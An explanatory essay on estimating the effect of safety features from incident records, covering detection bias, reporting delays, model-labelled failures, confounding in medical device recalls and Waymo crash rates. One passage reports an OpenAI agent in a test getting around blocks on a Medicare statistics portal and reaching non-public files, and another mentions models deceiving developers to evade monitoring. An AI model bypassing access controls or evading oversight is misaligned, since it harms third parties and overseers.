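Abraham and colleagues tested how well a database built from press reports tracks a mandatory record. For January 2019 to February 2025, they compared monthly counts of autonomous vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database with monthly counts of the collisions that companies must report to California. The database had at most 4 incidents in a month, while California received up to 22 collision reports.

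The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none. Reporters may take time to notice a collision, but allowing for a two-month lag raised the correlation to only 0.199, which wasn't statistically significant.

The researchers also used each series to assign every month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". The two assignments matched in 15.3% of months, when 9.7% would have matched by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible:

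kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Part of the disagreement comes from the design. The database covers incidents outside California and includes Teslas under human supervision. In 54% of months it had no incidents, and those months were assigned a phase that never occurred in California's data, so they could not have matched. The figures are approximate, since the paper counts 85 months in a period that contains 74. Still, an analyst who had only the press data could not have recovered the pattern of collisions.

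The press data sometimes moved in the wrong direction. In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Press-reported incidents across the industry rose in the following months, while the collisions Cruise was required to report fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The mandatory count was accurate, but it fell because the cars had stopped driving, so it doesn't show whether they had become safer per mile.

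Abraham and colleagues also compared press-reported incidents in the six months before and after each of 17 events, including fatal crashes, new regulations and company decisions. None of the changes was significant after correction for multiple tests. Of the eight events they expected to reduce incidents, three were followed by a decrease and four by an increase.

They consider this null result informative and suggest that companies respond to crashes so fast that each six-month window contains both the shock and the recovery. A simpler explanation is that there was too little data. With 75 incidents in 128 months, a typical six-month window contains three or four. A drop from four incidents to zero has a p-value of 0.125 in an exact test, so the data couldn't have revealed even an event that eliminated incidents.

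Dividing 39 incidents by California's 23.4 million miles gives a rate of 1.67 per million miles for the four years to November 2024. The rate declined slightly, but the trend had a p-value of 0.274. The mileage covers only California, although the incidents came from many places.

For these reasons, Abraham and colleagues propose that experts combine press records with knowledge of the industry to judge which phase a type of harm is in, rather than use the records to estimate rates. Public health agencies used incomplete case counts in this way during the COVID-19 pandemic. To demonstrate the method, Abraham and colleagues read the database's reports on driverless cars and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. They acknowledge that these reflect changes in how much the cars were driving, not in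 how safe they were. Anyone who follows the industry also already knew about these events, so the demonstration wasn't a blind test. Such judgments could help a regulator decide where to look first, but they can't provide a rate ratio for a safety feature, because even a well-informed judgment that incidents are "rapidly expanding" doesn't separate systems with the feature from those without it.

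### Features that change what people notice

Many safety features also detect failures. A reviewer that checks each command records the bad ones, including some it fails to stop. Suppose 1,000 failures would occur without review and 500 occur with it, but the operator detects 40% of failures without review and 80% with it. The operator would then count 400 failures in both cases.

| | Failures | Detected | Recorded failures |
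|---|---|---|---|
| Without review | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| With review | 500 | 80% | 400 |

The true ratio is 0.5 but the recorded ratio is 1.0, so review appears to have no effect even though it halves failures. If review had no effect, it would appear to double failures. Epidemiologists call this detection bias. Collecting more records would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

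The bias can also make a feature look better than it is. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. An operator that replaces human approval with an automatic check may lose some of those reports. If half of the human reports disappeared, recorded failures would fall by 19% even if the automatic check were no better than human approval.

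The definition of an incident can also affect the count. When a reviewer blocks a deletion, what would have been a harm becomes a near miss. A database that counts near misses may then show no improvement, while one that counts only actual harm does. California's law on the most advanced models requires developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. A developer with better monitoring will find more of these cases, so the number of reports is a poor measure of which company's models are more deceptive.

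A second source of reports can reveal how many failures the first one misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes how US aviation authorities combine reports from one main system and at least ten others on collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. One study estimated that these systems captured 91% of the collisions.

Capture-recapture, which ecologists developed for counting animals, is a standard way to make such an estimate. In the example above, suppose users independently report 30% of failures in both groups.

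| | Found by monitors | Reported by users | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without review | 400 | 300 | 120 | 400 × 300 / 120 = 1,000 |
| With review | 400 | 150 | 120 | 400 × 150 / 120 = 500 |

Without review, monitors found 120 of the 300 failures that users reported, which suggests that monitors find 40% of all failures. With review, they found 120 of 150, or 80%. The corrected ratio is 0.5. The method assumes that monitors are equally likely to find a failure whether or not users report it. In practice, a deleted database is obvious to both users and monitors, and both may miss a quiet data leak, so the estimated totals are usually too low. The ratio is still right if the totals with and without review are too low by the same proportion.

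### Failures that nobody has found yet

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending in an internal test got around blocks on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It reached non-public files, though OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI discovered the incident in August and emailed the responsible agency on September 10, 84 days after the first access. OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

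The Australian government's own systems didn't detect an OpenAI agent's Medicare breach, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026). OpenAI found it by searching its records for misaligned behavior. Without that search, the incident might never have been counted, so a developer that doesn't search will look safer than one that does. It is also unclear how many failures to record, because the agent may have affected three other government health websites.

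Disclosure can be slower for some kinds of failure than for others. OpenAI published six reports of model misbehavior on September 16, but Tom's Hardware notes that the Medicare case didn't appear to be among them. OpenAI's framework sets a slower disclosure process for cases that affect third parties. An analyst who counted the published reports that week would have missed one of the more serious cases.

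Reporting delays make new features look safer than they are, because their failures have had less time to be reported. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between an autonomous vehicle incident and its report. In their fitted delay curve, half of incidents are reported within about 17 days, but 18% take more than six months. Suppose an operator with similar delays introduces a feature that has no effect on failures, and an analyst compares the six months since then with the six months before. The records would contain about 69% of the recent failures and 86% of the earlier ones, so failures would appear to have fallen by about a fifth.

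One remedy is nowcasting, which divides each recent month's count by the share of failures that past delays suggest would be known by now. Abraham and colleagues do this, and for deepfakes the correction can multiply the latest month's count by up to five. The method assumes that delays stay the same, but a feature that speeds up detection shortens them. A simpler option is to give every failure the same time to surface, by counting only failures found within 90 days of the task and leaving out tasks from the last 90 days. Neither method accounts for failures that nobody ever finds.

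### When a language model labels the failures

Operators have too many logs for people to read, so they often use a language model to label failures, as Anthropic did when it graded sessions for harm. Suppose the model catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of tasks without a failure. The feature halves the failure rate in both rows of this table.

| True failures per 1,000, without and with the feature | Flagged per 1,000, without and with | Ratio of flagged tasks |
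|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5 | 18.9 and 14.5 | 0.76 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 10.9 and 10.4 | 0.96 |

As failures become rarer, a larger share of the flagged tasks are false alarms, which the feature doesn't reduce. A labeller that is right 99% of the time can therefore hide nearly all of the feature's effect.

If the error rates are known and equal in both groups, the analyst can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (share of true failures caught − false alarm rate)

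For the first row, (0.0189 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) gives 0.010, or 10 per 1,000. But the error rates may differ between reviewed and unreviewed tasks. A reviewed task's transcript contains the reviewer's objections, and a model that reads them may be more likely to label the task harmful.

Hand-checking a random sample in each group removes the need to assume equal error rates. The formula resembles AIPW. It starts with the model's labels and adds a correction from the tasks that a person also labeled, weighting each by 1 divided by the probability that the analyst selected it for checking. This probability corresponds to the propensity in AIPW, and the analyst knows it exactly.

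Suppose each group has 100,000 tasks, with the failure rates in the first row. In each group, people check 300 flagged tasks and 2,000 unflagged ones.

| | Without the feature | With the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the model flagged | 1,890 | 1,445 |
| True failures among 300 flagged tasks | 143 | 93 |
| True failures among 2,000 unflagged tasks | 2 | 1 |
| Estimated failures, flagged + unflagged | 901 + 98 = 999 | 448 + 49 = 497 |

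The corrected ratio is 0.50, compared with 0.76 from the model's labels alone. Its 95% interval is roughly 0.36 to 0.69, whereas checking every task by hand would give about 0.45 to 0.56. Much of the extra uncertainty comes from the three failures that the model missed, each standing for about 49 tasks. Finding one more or one fewer missed failure in either group would noticeably change the ratio. If the model gives a score instead of a yes or no, people can check more of the tasks that scored just below the cutoff for a flag, where missed failures are most likely.

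Checking against human labels only helps if the labellers judge the right thing. Abraham and colleagues tried weighting incidents by a severity field in the AI Incident Database and found that neither the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 nor the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018 was rated "Severe". They suspect that the field measures impact on society or regulation instead of physical harm. Even if labellers agreed perfectly on such a field, it couldn't be used to measure whether a feature saves lives.

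### Records that would settle these disputes

To compare the risk of a crash per mile with and without Autosteer, an analyst would need each car's mileage when it received the software and at every crash. Quality Control Systems Corp. suggests a survival analysis, with Teslas of the same models and years that never had Autopilot as a control group. The analyst would also need crash reports from police or insurers, because Tesla may not have known about every crash. A severe crash in a rural area, for example, could stop the car from transmitting data. To study the effect of using Autosteer rather than just having it, the analyst would also need records of when it was on.

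For software agents, Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and make them available to investigators. Public databases rarely contain this material because some of it is sensitive. Their aim is to explain individual incidents. To compare failure rates, an operator would also need to keep:

- a count of all tasks, including uneventful ones, with the feature's setting and the software version for each
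- separate dates for when each failure happened, when someone discovered it and when the operator reported it
- how the operator learned of each failure, such as from the feature, another monitor, a user or an outsider
- a random sample of tasks from both groups, labelled by people who can't see whether the feature was on.

An operator can also prevent much of the detection bias by running the reviewer on every task but letting it block actions in only some of them. In the other tasks, it just records its judgment. Both groups then have the same detector, and the operator can follow up its warnings in the same way. This uses as much computing as reviewing everything, and it lets some actions proceed after the reviewer has judged them dangerous, so an operator could reasonably limit it to actions that are easy to undo.

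## Are systems with the feature comparable to systems without it?

Even with perfect counts, a comparison can mislead if the systems with the feature were riskier to begin with, as the reviewed tasks were in the action-review example. AI medical devices are a good test of whether adjusting for this difference can solve the problem, because two research teams have studied the same safety feature in nearly the same set of devices.

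The feature is clinical validation, meaning a test of the device on patients or their data before release, and the failure is a recall. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI devices through a route called 510(k), which doesn't require prospective testing on people. Only some manufacturers test anyway.

### Two studies of recalls

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recall events, 109 of which involved diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. In a logistic regression, devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7).

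This is an association, but Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the lack of required clinical studies was "one of the most important drivers of the recalls". In the *PROACTIVE-AI* model for predicting recalls, the number of clinical trial patients was the most influential variable. The paper presents this as agreeing with Lee and colleagues, but the model uses their dataset, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

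*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them.

| Clinical study in the public file | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

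Before any adjustment, devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled as devices with one. The researchers then modelled the hazard, which is the rate of recall at a given time among devices not yet recalled. In their Weibull model, the hazard can rise or fall steadily as a device ages, and each device characteristic multiplies it by a constant called the hazard ratio.

With more than 30 characteristics and only 43 recalls, an ordinary regression would give very unstable estimates. Ren and colleagues used a Bayesian model with a "regularized horseshoe" prior, which assumes that most characteristics matter little. This prior pulls weak estimates toward a hazard ratio of 1 and changes strong ones much less. If the model and prior are right, a 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability.

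| Characteristic | Hazard ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Software combined with hardware | 4.45 | 1.92 to 10.66 |
| Safety notice in European records only | 4.28 | 1.01 to 13.10 |
| Reported problem with how people used the device | 3.33 | 0.97 to 10.71 |
| Not eligible for review by an outside body | 1.67 | 0.86 to 5.05 |
| Missing information on clinical studies | 1.39 | 0.84 to 3.52 |
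| Not eligible to report malfunctions in summary form | 0.48 | 0.13 to 1.09 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that missing information is associated with a higher hazard, although the interval for the hazard ratio includes 1. They count an association as present if the probability that it goes in the stated direction is at least 80%. With a flat prior, about 40% of characteristics with no effect would pass that test in one direction or the other. The horseshoe prior makes this less common, but the standard is still loose. For devices known to have no clinical study, the paper's predicted recall probabilities imply a hazard ratio of about 1.3.

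The drop from 3.0 to 1.3 doesn't show that confounders explain most of the difference. Some of the drop comes from the prior, which pulls weak effects toward 1. The model also adjusts for problems reported after release. If poor validation leads to problems that then lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the effect the model is supposed to estimate, as adjusting for birthweight did in the smoking studies. A European safety notice is a manufacturer's announcement of a corrective action, so the notice and the US recall may even record the same event. The crude ratio probably overstates the effect of validation, and the adjusted ratio may well understate it.

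### Five rival explanations

**Device type.** Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, but only 2.1% of standalone software. Ren and colleagues adjusted for this difference. Lee and colleagues adjusted for clinical specialty but not for hardware. If device type explained the whole difference in recalls between devices with and without a validation study, hardware combinations would have to make up 57% of the devices without a study and 5% of those with one. That split is unlikely, so device type probably explains only part of the difference.

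**Time on the market.** In Lee and colleagues' data, 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year of clearance and 8.2% within five. If the unvalidated devices had been on sale for nearly five years and the validated ones for one, the unvalidated devices would have about 2.4 times as many recalls even if validation had no effect. Their regression adjusts only for whether the FDA cleared a device before 2020 or later, which groups a device from January 2020 with one from late 2024. Ren and colleagues' hazard model handles this better because it compares devices of the same age. But the characteristics they list don't include the year of authorization, so changes in technology or in the FDA's practice could still confound the result.

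Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' data but had 92% of the recall events, about ten times as many per device as other companies. After adjustment, their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch faster. Heavier use could also explain the difference, because it gives faults more chances to appear. If a fault appears on average once in 10,000 scans, the chance of seeing it is 10% over 1,000 scans and 86% over 20,000. Neither Lee and colleagues' study nor Ren and colleagues' adjusted for use, and the latter didn't adjust for the type of company either.

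A recall happens only if someone notices a fault and the manufacturer acts on it. A manufacturer that paid for a clinical study may also follow up complaints more thoroughly, leading to more recalls. This detection bias would make validation look less useful than it is. Lee and colleagues adjusted for scrutiny only to the extent that public companies attract more of it. Ren and colleagues included the databases in which problem reports appeared, but the number of reports depends both on how closely people watch a device and on how badly it works.

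**Incomplete public files.** Both teams relied on public FDA documents. Lee and colleagues treated devices without reported validation as having none, while Ren and colleagues put the 180 devices with missing information in their own group. These bounds show how much the missing information could matter:

| Assumption about the 180 devices | Crude recall ratio, no study to study |
|---|---|
| All had a study | 2.1 |
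| None had a study | 2.9 |
| Only the 167 without a recall had a study | 6.7 |
| Only the 13 recalled ones had a study | 0.9 |

The last two rows are extreme cases, but they show that filling in the missing files could by itself make the association much stronger or eliminate it. The available files also lack detail. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which compiled the device data, reports that details of the study design were given for only 4 of the 13 recalled devices with a clinical study.

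| Explanation | Lee and colleagues adjusted for | Ren and colleagues adjusted for |
|---|---|---|
| Device type | Specialty | Specialty, hardware, implants |
| Time on the market | Cleared before or after 2020 | Age of the device |
| Company size | Public or private | Nothing |
| Closer scrutiny | Nothing direct | Source of problem reports |
| Incomplete files | Nothing | Separate group for missing information |

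An analyst could combine the two sets of variables, since both teams started from the FDA's list. But with 43 to 60 recalled devices, the effective sample size under Phillips and colleagues' rule is 215 to 300, which is too small for a detailed adjustment.

A useful check for bias is to look for an apparent effect on a negative control, which is an outcome the feature can't affect. Clinical validation of an algorithm should prevent diagnostic errors but have little effect on physical hazards such as a part that breaks. If devices without validation also had three times as many recalls for physical hazards, something other than validation would probably be responsible. But Lee and colleagues counted only 14 such recalls, so the test could detect only a large bias.

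### Confounding in both directions

The action-review example had what epidemiologists call confounding by indication. The patients who most need a treatment get it, so the treatment looks less effective than it is. The same could happen with devices. The FDA reviews high-risk devices itself instead of leaving them to an outside body. If it also asks for clinical studies of these devices more often, validated devices will be riskier from the start than unvalidated ones.

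Confounding by risk can also distort records of how well an alarm works. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, consider a program that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians give follow-up appointments mostly to those at highest risk. Suppose the program flags 1,000 patients, half with a 40% risk of returning and half with a 20% risk. Clinicians follow up 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. That leaves 100 higher-risk and 400 lower-risk patients without follow-up, and 24% of them return. If no one had received follow-up, 30% of the flagged patients would have returned. The program looks less accurate than it is because clinicians acted on the risks it identified.

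Careful developers create the opposite bias because they tend to adopt many safeguards at once. In this invented example, there are five features, and none of them affects the failure rate. Agents from careful developers run half of all tasks and have 1 failure per 1,000 tasks. Agents from careless developers run the other half and have 4 failures per 1,000. Careful developers adopt each feature with 80% probability and careless ones with 20%, independently for each feature.

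- With any one feature: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 failures per 1,000
- Without it: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.4 failures per 1,000

The rate ratio is 0.47, so each of the five useless features appears to cut failures by more than half. An analyst can't measure care directly but could compare developers that have the same number of the other four features. This moves the ratio to 0.81, which is much closer to the correct value of 1. Some bias remains because the number of other features is an imperfect measure of care.

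The two kinds of confounding can also cancel. In the action-review example, the riskier mix of reviewed tasks multiplied the rate ratio by 2.125. If care multiplied it by 0.47 and the two acted independently, their product would be 1.0, and the crude comparison would be right by accident. Analysts often just "sign the bias", as *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) puts it, by working out whether a missing confounder would push the estimate up or down. That isn't enough when confounders push in both directions with unknown strength.

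### Observational answers checked against experiments

Researchers can test adjustment methods on data where an experiment has already measured the effect. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, did this with 663 advertising experiments on Facebook. In each experiment, the platform randomly assigned users to a test group, who could see an advertiser's ad, or a control group, who could not. Some users in the test group did not see the ad, because exposure depended on how often they visited and which ads won the automatic auctions for space on their screens.

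The researchers then ignored the control group and compared test-group users who saw the ad with those who didn't, as an analyst with only ordinary logs would have to. They adjusted for over 5,000 user characteristics, including past purchases and Facebook's predictions of how each user would respond. One method was double machine learning, and the other compared users who had similar estimated probabilities of seeing the ad. The table gives the median ratio of the response rate with the ad to the rate without it.

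| Response | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a page | 1.29 | 1.83 | 2.73 |
| Middle step, such as adding to a cart | 1.18 | 1.58 | 2.76 |
| Final step, such as a purchase | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.64 |

The experiments found that ads typically raised final responses by 5%, while double machine learning estimated 24%. Double machine learning came closer to the experiment than the raw comparison did in about four fifths of cases, and it removed at least half of the raw comparison's error in more than half of them. But even where the experiment found a clear effect, the double machine learning estimate differed significantly from the experimental one 75% of the time.

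Gordon and colleagues consider this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". In each auction, Facebook decides who sees an ad, and it doesn't keep most of the information it uses to decide. Operators of AI agents could have the same problem. A developer might turn on action review because a task feels risky, or a routing program might turn it on based on a score that nobody saves. The log may then lack the variable that determined whether review was on, even if it contains thousands of others.

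The error may be a different size for safety features than for ads. An operator can log the exact rule that decides which actions get reviewed, which would be very hard for an advertising platform. Safety features may also have larger effects than ads, and a given bias is less likely to hide a large effect. In the ad campaigns, double machine learning overstated the ratios by a median factor of 1.2 to 1.4. A bias of 1.4 against a safety feature would turn a true rate ratio of 0.8 into 1.1, hiding the benefit completely, but it would turn 0.5 into only 0.7. Errors in individual campaigns were often much larger, so even a large apparent effect isn't reliable when the log doesn't record why actions were chosen for review.

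Results in medicine are better. In 2023, the RCT-DUPLICATE project reported its attempt to reproduce 32 drug trials from insurance claims in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*. Wang and Schneeweiss matched each trial's patients, treatments, comparison, outcome and timing as closely as the claims allowed. The correlation between the trial and database results was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that could be matched closely and 0.53 for the other 16, according to Becaris Publishing's *Can real-world evidence studies replicate the results of randomized clinical trials?* The researchers made this split after the fact. A high correlation also doesn't rule out bias, since it would stay the same if every database result were 20% too favorable.

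*Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* explains that the project chose trials it could plausibly reproduce because claims data recorded their treatments and main outcomes. Agreement is weaker across a wider set of studies. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 106 pairs of trials and observational imitations and found a correlation of 0.58 between their results. The difference between the two results was within the range expected from chance in 79% of pairs, compared with about 95% if chance were the only cause of differences. Among the 62 pairs with more closely matched designs, the correlation was 0.83.

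On average, the observational results in the review were almost unbiased, at 0.97 times the trial results, but an average can hide large errors in both directions. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* covers 29 earlier reviews, with a median ratio of 0.92 between observational and trial results. But it classed 43.2% of the differences as extreme, and in 17.6% of comparisons the two results differed significantly in opposite directions. A regulator judging one safety feature needs an accurate estimate for that feature, which a good average doesn't guarantee.

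The close matches in medicine usually compared two drugs for the same condition, so both groups of patients needed treatment. The equivalent for AI agents would be to compare two kinds of action review on tasks an operator had already chosen for review. Comparing review with no review is more like comparing treated patients with people who never saw a doctor. Of the 106 pairs, 99 concerned drugs and only 2 medical devices, so they provide little direct evidence about software.

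### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

An analyst who can't measure a confounder can calculate how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. One common measure is the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the formula for a risk ratio RR above 1:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

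For a ratio below 1, the analyst first takes its inverse. The action-review ratio of 0.5 becomes 2, so the E-value is 2 + √2 ≈ 3.4. A hidden confounder could explain the whole apparent benefit if, after adjustment for everything measured, it were 3.4 times as common in one group as in the other and multiplied the risk of failure by 3.4. If one association is weaker, the other has to be stronger. Associations of a and b can produce a bias of at most a × b / (a + b − 1), so associations of 2.5 and 6 would also be enough.

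In the example of careful developers, carelessness is four times as common without the feature as with it, and it quadruples the failure rate. Both associations, at 4, exceed 3.4, and this confounder did produce a ratio of 0.47 for a useless feature.

The E-value formula also works for odds ratios and hazard ratios if the outcome occurs in less than 15% of cases, as recalls do.

| Result | Ratio and 95% interval | E-value | E-value for the end of the interval nearest 1 |
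|---|---|---|---|
| Invented action review | 0.50 (0.39 to 0.64) | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Lee and colleagues, no validation | 2.8 (1.6 to 4.7) | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Ren and colleagues, missing information | 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52) | 2.1 | 1 |

An E-value of 1 in the last column means the interval already includes the possibility of no effect, so no confounder is needed to explain the result.

The E-value of 5.0 for Lee and colleagues' result is less reassuring when compared with the effect of hardware, a known confounder that they didn't adjust for. Ren and colleagues found that combining software with hardware multiplied the hazard of recall by 4.45. With an association that strong, hardware would have to be at least 5.9 times as common among unvalidated devices as among validated ones to explain the whole odds ratio of 2.8. To bring the lower end of the interval down to 1, it might need to be only 1.9 times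 as common, which is quite plausible.

*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends this kind of comparison. It also recommends naming possible confounders and reporting an E-value for the confidence interval as well as the estimate, because readers easily misinterpret a single number. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* notes that an E-value doesn't correct for confounding. It is calculated from the ratio alone, so a badly biased study with a large ratio gets a large E-value. NHTSA's ratio of 0.61 for Autosteer has an E-value of about 2.7, but the missing miles could have produced the entire reduction without any confounder.

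Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) developed an alternative for linear regression. It expresses a confounder's strength as the share of the remaining variation that it explains in the feature and in the outcome, after adjustment for measured variables. If these shares are R²(feature) and R²(outcome), the largest possible bias is:

bias = standard error × √( df × R²(outcome) × R²(feature) / (1 − R²(feature)) )

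Here df is the number of records minus the number of coefficients. The robustness value is the share of each that a confounder would have to explain to reduce the estimate to zero. *Long Story Short* (2021) extends the approach to flexible machine learning. Its example estimates how demand responds to price, and the robustness values were only about 1% to 2%. Differences in income that the data didn't capture could plausibly overturn the result, according to the paper.

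A linear regression on 200,000 tasks in the invented action-review data gives a reduction of 1.25 failures per 1,000, with a standard error of about 0.23. The robustness value of 1.2% makes this result sound fragile, while the E-value of 3.4 makes it sound fairly robust.

We can resolve this by comparing both numbers with task risk, the confounder the operator measured. Task risk explains 36% of the variation in which tasks get review but only 0.05% of the remaining variation in failure, because even high-risk tasks rarely fail. A hidden confounder with the same two shares could bias the estimate by 1.7 failures per 1,000, more than the entire effect. High-risk tasks are also four times as common with review as without it, and they fail four times as often as low-risk tasks. Both ratios exceed the E-value of 3.4. By either method, a second confounder as strong as task risk, but biasing the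 estimate in the opposite direction, could explain the whole benefit.

The comparison depends on how the analyst defines "as strong as". *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that there are many ways to define the relative importance of measured and unmeasured variables, and each leads to a different robustness check. An analyst could choose a definition for the result it gives, as easily as a model, so the analysis plan should specify one in advance. The analyst must still choose a plausible strength, and *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that sensitivity analysis usually requires direct judgments about how large the biases could be. For a safety feature, the people best placed to make these judgments are those who know why some developers adopted it and others didn't.

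## What the reported uncertainty covers and leaves out

A standard 95% interval shows how much an estimate could vary by chance if the analyst has counted correctly, measured every confounder and used the right model. It doesn't include uncertainty about whether those assumptions hold.

### Building the interval

In the invented action-review example, the standardized failure rates are 1.25 per 1,000 tasks with review and 2.5 without it. If tasks fail independently, the standard error of a count is roughly its square root. The interval for the rate ratio then takes four steps:

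1. With review, high-risk work had 160 failures in 80,000 tasks and low-risk work had 10 in 20,000. The standard errors of the two rates are √160 / 80 = 0.158 and √10 / 20 = 0.158 per 1,000. Their average has a standard error of √(0.158² + 0.158²) / 2 = 0.112, which is 8.9% of 1.25.
2. Without review, the same calculation gives 0.230, which is 9.2% of 2.5.
3. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about √(0.089² + 0.092²) = 0.128.
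4. The interval runs from 0.5 / e^(1.96 × 0.128) to 0.5 × e^(1.96 × 0.128), or 0.39 to 0.64.

The 10 failures in reviewed low-risk work add as much uncertainty as the 160 in reviewed high-risk work, because each of those 10 represents more tasks.

Tasks in one deployment share code, permissions and users, so their failures tend to cluster, which makes independence doubtful. Suppose the tasks come from 200 deployments of 1,000 tasks each, and the operator turns review on or off for whole deployments. A correlation of 0.003 between tasks in the same deployment then multiplies the variance by 1 + 999 × 0.003 ≈ 4, according to the formula for cluster trials. This doubles the standard error and widens the interval to 0.30–0.83.

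Because failures are rare, even a correlation of 0.003 means that deployments' failure rates have a standard deviation of about 2.2 per 1,000 around an average of 1.65. An analyst can account for this variation with a cluster-robust standard error or by repeatedly resampling whole deployments. Both methods need many deployments, and with only a handful they usually give intervals that are too narrow.

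### Few failures, or none

The square-root rule is unreliable for small counts. For three failures it gives 3 ± 3.4, which includes negative numbers even though a count can't be negative. The exact Poisson interval is 0.62 to 8.77. If the true average were 0.62, three or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and if it were 8.77, three or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

An analyst can calculate an interval for a rate ratio from the share of failures that occurred with the feature. In the invented data, 10 of the 90 failures in low-risk work occurred with review. The exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval for that share is 5.5% to 19.5%. Low-risk work had four times as many unreviewed tasks as reviewed ones, so the rate ratio is 4 × share / (1 − share), and its interval is 0.23 to 0.97. The standard method gave 0.26 to 0.96.

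If there are no failures in n independent tasks, the analyst can use the rule of three, which sets the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 3 / n. With a true failure rate of p, the chance of no failures is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is 3. The upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval is 3.7 / n. By the rule of three, an agent that completes 3,000 tasks without a failure could still fail once in 1,000 tasks. If clustering multiplies the variance by four, those 3,000 tasks count as roughly 750 independent ones, and the limit rises to 4 per 1,000.

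These are 95% confidence intervals, which means that if the sampling were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true rate. This doesn't mean that any one of them has a 95% probability of containing it. A credible interval does give that probability, but the analyst has to start with a prior, which describes how likely each rate seemed before the data came in.

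The prior matters most when failures are few. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, a flat prior gives a 95% credible upper limit of 1 per 1,000, the same as the rule of three. A common type of prior with a mean of one failure per 1,000 tasks lowers the limit to 3 / (1,000 + 3,000), or 0.75 per 1,000. If the prior's mean is one failure per 27,000 tasks, the limit falls to 0.1 per 1,000, almost entirely because of the prior. With the 330 failures in the action-review example, most reasonable priors would give nearly the same interval as the standard method.

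### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo operates driverless taxis in several US cities and regularly publishes comparisons with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo's Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver through January 2025. The Waymo crash data came from reports that NHTSA requires of companies operating automated vehicles. The human benchmarks came from police-reported crashes and state mileage data for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places.

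Waymo's cars had an estimated 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, with a 95% interval of 39% to 99%. At the human rate Waymo now uses, 0.21 per million miles, human drivers would have had about 12 such crashes over the roughly 57 million miles studied, so the estimate rests on about two Waymo crashes. The interval is narrower for more common crashes, such as intersection crashes between vehicles with any reported injury, which were 96% less frequent (87% to 99%).

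Waymo's Safety Impact page now covers 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It gives each reduction as a percentage and a number of crashes, and the counts in this table were calculated from those two figures. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals for Waymo's count and treat the human rate as known.

| Crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
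| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

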